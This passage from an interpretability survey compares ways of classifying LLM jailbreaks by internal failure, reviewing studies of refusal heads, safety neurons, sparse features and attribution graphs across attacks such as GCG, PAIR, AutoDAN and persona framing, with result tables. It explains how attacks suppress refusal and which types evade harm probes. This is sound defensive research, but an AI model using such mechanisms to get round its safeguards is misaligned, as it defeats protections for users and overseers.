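5. Test the groups on attacks and models that played no part in the earlier steps. Write down the expected group for each new attack before measuring it. If an attack's text family predicts its response to an intervention as well as its internal group does, the internal measurements have added little.

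### Choosing what to measure

| Material | What it captures | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions | How strongly the model registers harm or leans towards refusing | Misses anything outside the chosen directions |
| Decomposed activations | The strongest patterns across prompts, tokens and activation dimensions | The patterns have no names and may track style |
| Neurons | Which individual units support or undermine refusal | Many candidates, and hours of expert work |
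| Circuits | How much particular attention heads and layers push towards refusing or agreeing | The analyst has to locate and check the components in each model |
| Sparse features | Changes in many narrow concepts | Needs a separately trained autoencoder for each model |
| Attribution graphs | How features influence each other and the output | Needs a simplified copy of the model and a lot of labelling |

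Harmfulness and refusal directions are the easiest to start with, and their meaning is fairly clear because researchers choose it in advance. The other materials can reveal failures nobody thought to look for, but the analyst then has to interpret them.

#### Decomposed activations

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, stacked the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional block and approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

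block ≈ *a*₁ ∘ *b*₁ ∘ *c*₁ + … + *a*₂₀ ∘ *b*₂₀ ∘ *c*₂₀

For each pattern, *a* gives its strength in each prompt, *b* at each token position, and *c* in each activation dimension. The symbol ∘ means multiplying every combination of entries from *a*, *b* and *c*. A prompt's 20 values of *a*, one per pattern, serve as its signature. A classifier trained on these values separated jailbreaks from benign prompts well in all eight models.

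The study doesn't compare attack types with each other, and its prompts are mostly instructions such as persona overrides, with no GCG or PAIR attacks. Three of the eight models were base models, which have no safety training and so no trained refusal for a jailbreak to defeat. Jailbreak prompts still separated from the other prompts in these models, so at least part of the "trace" must reflect the prompts themselves rather than what goes wrong when a jailbreak succeeds.

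Kadali and Papalexakis also tested a defence on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety mechanisms disabled. They skipped the layers where the classifier was most confident that it had found a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled output as a success, and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play, which could reflect a real difference between attack types or just how common such prompts were in the test set.

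#### Neurons

Zhang and colleagues' system, NeuroBreak, analyses individual neurons. It finds the 1% of neurons that matter most when the model responds safely to jailbreaks, then discards any that are also among the most important for ordinary text. It describes each remaining neuron by whether its weights point towards or away from harmfulness and whether its output on a given prompt pushes towards or away from it. A neuron's weights can point away from harmfulness even when its output pushes towards it during an attack.

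A security researcher used the system to compare attacks on Llama-3-8B. Disabling the safety neurons identified for AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates automatically, weakened the model's defences against GPTFUZZER and human-written jailbreaks much more than against TAP. AutoDAN, GPTFUZZER and the human-written jailbreaks put a template in front of the request, while TAP rewrites the request. The internal grouping therefore matches a visible difference between the prompts. The result comes from one person's case study of one model, with TAP as the only rewriting attack.

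Another researcher's experiment shows why step 4 requires an intervention. Disabling the last-layer neurons that pushed towards harmfulness seemed to make the model safer, judging by that layer's activations. But disabling such neurons in every layer lowered the model's safety score from about 0.6 to 0.5. The researcher concluded that some of them help activate later neurons that support refusal, a role that would have been hidden if neurons were named by the direction they push.

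#### Circuits

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied seven attacks on five models. They scored each attention head and layer by how much more it promotes a refusing word, such as "Sorry", than an agreeing word, such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

He and colleagues report that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head to some degree. Their figures support the claim about the agreement head, which was more active than it was for plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of attack and model, though sometimes only slightly. The claim about the refusal head is too strong, because in eight of those combinations it stayed within 3% of its level for plain harmful requests.

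The table shows their refusal-head figures rescaled as in step 2, so 0 is the level for harmless requests and 1 is the level for plain harmful ones.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.43 | −0.01 | −0.49 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.52 | 0.23 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
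| DeepInception | 0.16 | 0.68 | −1.04 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| AutoDAN | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| GPTFUZZER | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Rescaling matters most for Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, where the refusal head is about half active even on harmless requests. The published activations under ReNeLLM are similar in Llama-2-7B (0.38) and Llama-3-8B (0.35). After rescaling, ReNeLLM partly suppresses the head in Llama-2-7B but pushes it below its harmless-request level in Llama-3-8B.

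The table allows a small test of text families. He and colleagues class ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which both wrap the request in another task, as rule-based. These two attacks differ by less than 0.25 in four of the five models, but by 0.65 in Vicuna-13B. AutoDAN and GPTFUZZER, the two evolutionary attacks, differ by more than 0.4 in three of the five. The rule-based attacks are therefore fairly similar on this measure and the evolutionary attacks are not, but two pairs are far too few to judge a taxonomy.

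Some very different prompts have matching signatures. GCG appends gibberish and PAIR produces readable text, but in Llama-2-7B both leave the refusal head at full strength and raise the agreement head to 98% of its level for harmless requests. An analyst who studied only that model would probably group the two attacks together. But in Vicuna-13B, the agreement head reaches 99% of that level under GCG and only 34% under PAIR.

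#### Attacks that work after an initial refusal

An attack can succeed even when the refusal head is fully active at first, because the model sometimes begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. He et al. followed the response to one AutoDAN prompt token by token. The refusal head was active during the opening apology, then its activity faded and the model went on to help.

This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B complied with PAIR prompts despite a high refusal reading in the study by Chua and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B, refusing words stayed likely through the last layer on PAIR prompts, so the high reading in Llama-3.1-8B may have correctly predicted the first sentence of the reply. The model would then comply later in the reply, which a measurement taken before the reply can't detect.

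#### Does every attack hide the harm?

He and colleagues also conclude that the core mechanism of all these attacks is to make the model perceive a harmful request as safe. They base this on probes that classed most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. But the probes only approached 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards, so the early readings are the least reliable. The later readings fit at least two kinds of failure better than one, because in the final layers of Llama-2-7B the probes still classed ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts as safe but classed PAIR and AutoDAN prompts as harmful.

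Across the five models, the probe readings correlated with the activity of the two heads at 0.64 to 0.79. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the heads using words derived from the probes' directions. They also selected the heads by their contribution to the output and did not switch them off to see whether behaviour changed.

#### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

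*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses these features to explain why one particular prompt works. Its method, LOCA, pairs up the tokens of a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refuses. It changes one feature at one token to its value in the plain request, choosing the change that should bring the model's first word closest to a refusal, then recalculates and repeats. In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes on average were enough to produce a refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Kumar and Ahuja mostly judged refusal by the first word of the reply, which is risky because some models apologize and then comply.

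In one example, an AutoDAN prompt told the model it was in a special developer mode. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one that responds to harmless coding requests. This suggests that the prompt worked partly by making the request seem like ordinary programming. In an early layer, restoring refusal took five changes. Kumar and Ahuja couldn't explain the last one, which strengthened a feature that responds to mostly harmless questions.

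Kumar and Ahuja argue that a single jailbreak strategy may work through different concepts on different requests. They don't test this by attack type, but an analyst could use their method to list the features that restore refusal for each prompt, then check whether the lists overlap more within an attack type than between types. If the lists don't, the attack type is too broad to have a single internal label.

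Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for features that many jailbreaks share. Using five template attacks, they compared the features on the words of a harmful request alone with those on the same words inside a jailbreak, and steered the features that changed consistently. They then tested the defence on a different template attack and six rewriting attacks. On these new attacks, it balanced safety and usefulness better than similar steering with ordinary activations in all four models. Step 5 calls for this kind of split between attacks, although a defence that works on new attacks may be acting only on a last step that all the attacks share.

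Before selecting features, Assogba and colleagues discarded any that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because such changes probably reflect style. This is sensible for their purpose, but it could also discard features that reflect a failure common to every attack. Someone building a classification should instead keep these features separate and check whether they also change when a harmless request is put in the same template. The method also needs the original request to appear word for word in the jailbreak, so it can't produce signatures for rewritten or encoded requests.

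Their defence often needed tens to hundreds of features to work well, whereas LOCA needed about six for a single prompt. We would expect this difference if different prompts depend on different features, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two methods intervene in different ways.

#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features influence each other and the model's output. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), researchers usually compute one on a linear stand-in for the model with its attention patterns frozen, then have to label groups of features by hand.

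Wagle and colleagues built graphs for 30 pairs of benign and attack prompts and measured how much each attack changed the strength of the benign prompt's main paths. Larger changes correlated with attack success (0.46), especially among ten attacks that shift from a harmless topic to a harmful one (0.87). But only four attacks succeeded. Three were topic-shifting attacks and the fourth had a similar structure, so the results can't show how different types of successful attack compare.

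The benign prompts were also not plain versions of the harmful requests, so a changed path could come from the harmful content rather than the jailbreak. When Wagle and colleagues tried 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, the measure was exactly zero every time because the two graphs shared no paths to compare. They also disabled the three strongest new features in each of the four successful attacks, but this did not restore refusal in any of them. The method is currently better suited to studying a few closely matched prompts than to sorting a large collection.

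### Checking whether groups are stable

In July 2026, Kwon reported an exploratory attempt to map an existing taxonomy of prompt attacks with a harm probe. The probe still detected harm in requests that used role-play or a change of tense, but not in requests written in encodings the model couldn't decode, including Base64 and Morse code. Kwon had predicted that this blind spot would shrink steadily as models grew, but it did not do so across the three sizes tested. Results for individual techniques also weren't comparable across models.

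Some of the unregistered encodings may have been failed attacks, which keeping only successful prompts, as in step 1, would exclude.

The *JailbreakScope* figures show that instability also occurs with attacks other than encodings, and between related models. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama, and the heads that matter for refusal are in the same places in both. Yet ReNeLLM leaves the refusal head at full strength in Vicuna-7B and less than half active in Llama-2-7B, so finding the same circuit in two models doesn't show that an attack affects it in the same way.

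Analysts should compare how models group attacks before they compare the readings for individual attacks. Two models may give different readings for every attack but still group the attacks alike. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the groupings agree. If the groupings differ too, each classification applies only to its own model. Comparing copies of a model trained with different random seeds would show how much of the disagreement comes from chance.

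The measuring tool can also change the result. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented* (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through training data. Changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder altered the exact mix of features, but the main contrast between two kinds of backdoor attack remained. A jailbreak classification should be checked the same way, because a group that disappears when the analyst switches to another reasonable autoencoder, layer or probe probably doesn't correspond to a distinct failure.

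### Why surface groups are still useful

An input filter processes a prompt before the main model does, so it must classify the prompt from its text. Giarrusso and colleagues designed their families of techniques with jailbreak detection in mind. A filter that recognizes encoded text can block it regardless of whether the encoding would have hidden the harmful content or merely confused the model.

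Outsiders also can't read the activations of closed models, which are often the targets. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from experienced red-teamers working against deployed safeguards. The companies that own these models could measure internal failures, but everyone else has to describe the attacks by their prompts and results.

Benchmarks such as the one that Maple and colleagues built need labels that stay the same for every model, which internal groups can't guarantee.

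Surface groups also help researchers plan internal experiments. Without them, it would be hard to choose a varied set of attacks or decide which to hold out for testing. Surface groups sometimes match an internal difference, as the division between templates and rewriting did in NeuroBreak.

### A record with two fields

A record of an attack can have separate fields for surface form and internal failure. The surface field should allow several values, because many attacks combine techniques. The internal field needs a separate entry for each model, with the evidence for that entry.

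The entries below use results from Chua and colleagues for persona framing and code disguise, from Chowdhury and colleagues for persona framing, and from Kwon for prefill.

| Attack type | Surface form | Internal failure, by model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Character instructions, often with a scenario and output rules | Llama-3.1-8B: registers harm but shows little sign of refusing. Gemma-2-9B: the harm signal fades before the reply. Qwen-2.5-7B: unclear, because both signals remain | Readings, plus an intervention that restored refusal on the requests used to design it |
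| Code disguise | Harmful request presented as a programming task | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: little sign of registering harm before the reply | Readings only |
| Prefill | Agreeable opening placed in the model's reply | Qwen2.5-1.5B: registers harm, but refusal fails early in the reply | Readings, plus an intervention that partly restored refusal |

A full record would also give the layers and token positions, the number of successful prompts, and the names of the specific attacks. For example, the code-disguise entry is based only on CodeAttack. CodeChameleon has a similar surface form, but the entry shouldn't include it without measurements in the same models.

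Someone choosing attacks for a benchmark could sort the records by surface form. A developer who has patched Llama-3.1-8B against persona framing could look for other attacks where the model registers harm but doesn't refuse, and test the fix on those first. When a new model comes out, the surface fields stay the same, and the entries for the new model's internals start as "unknown".
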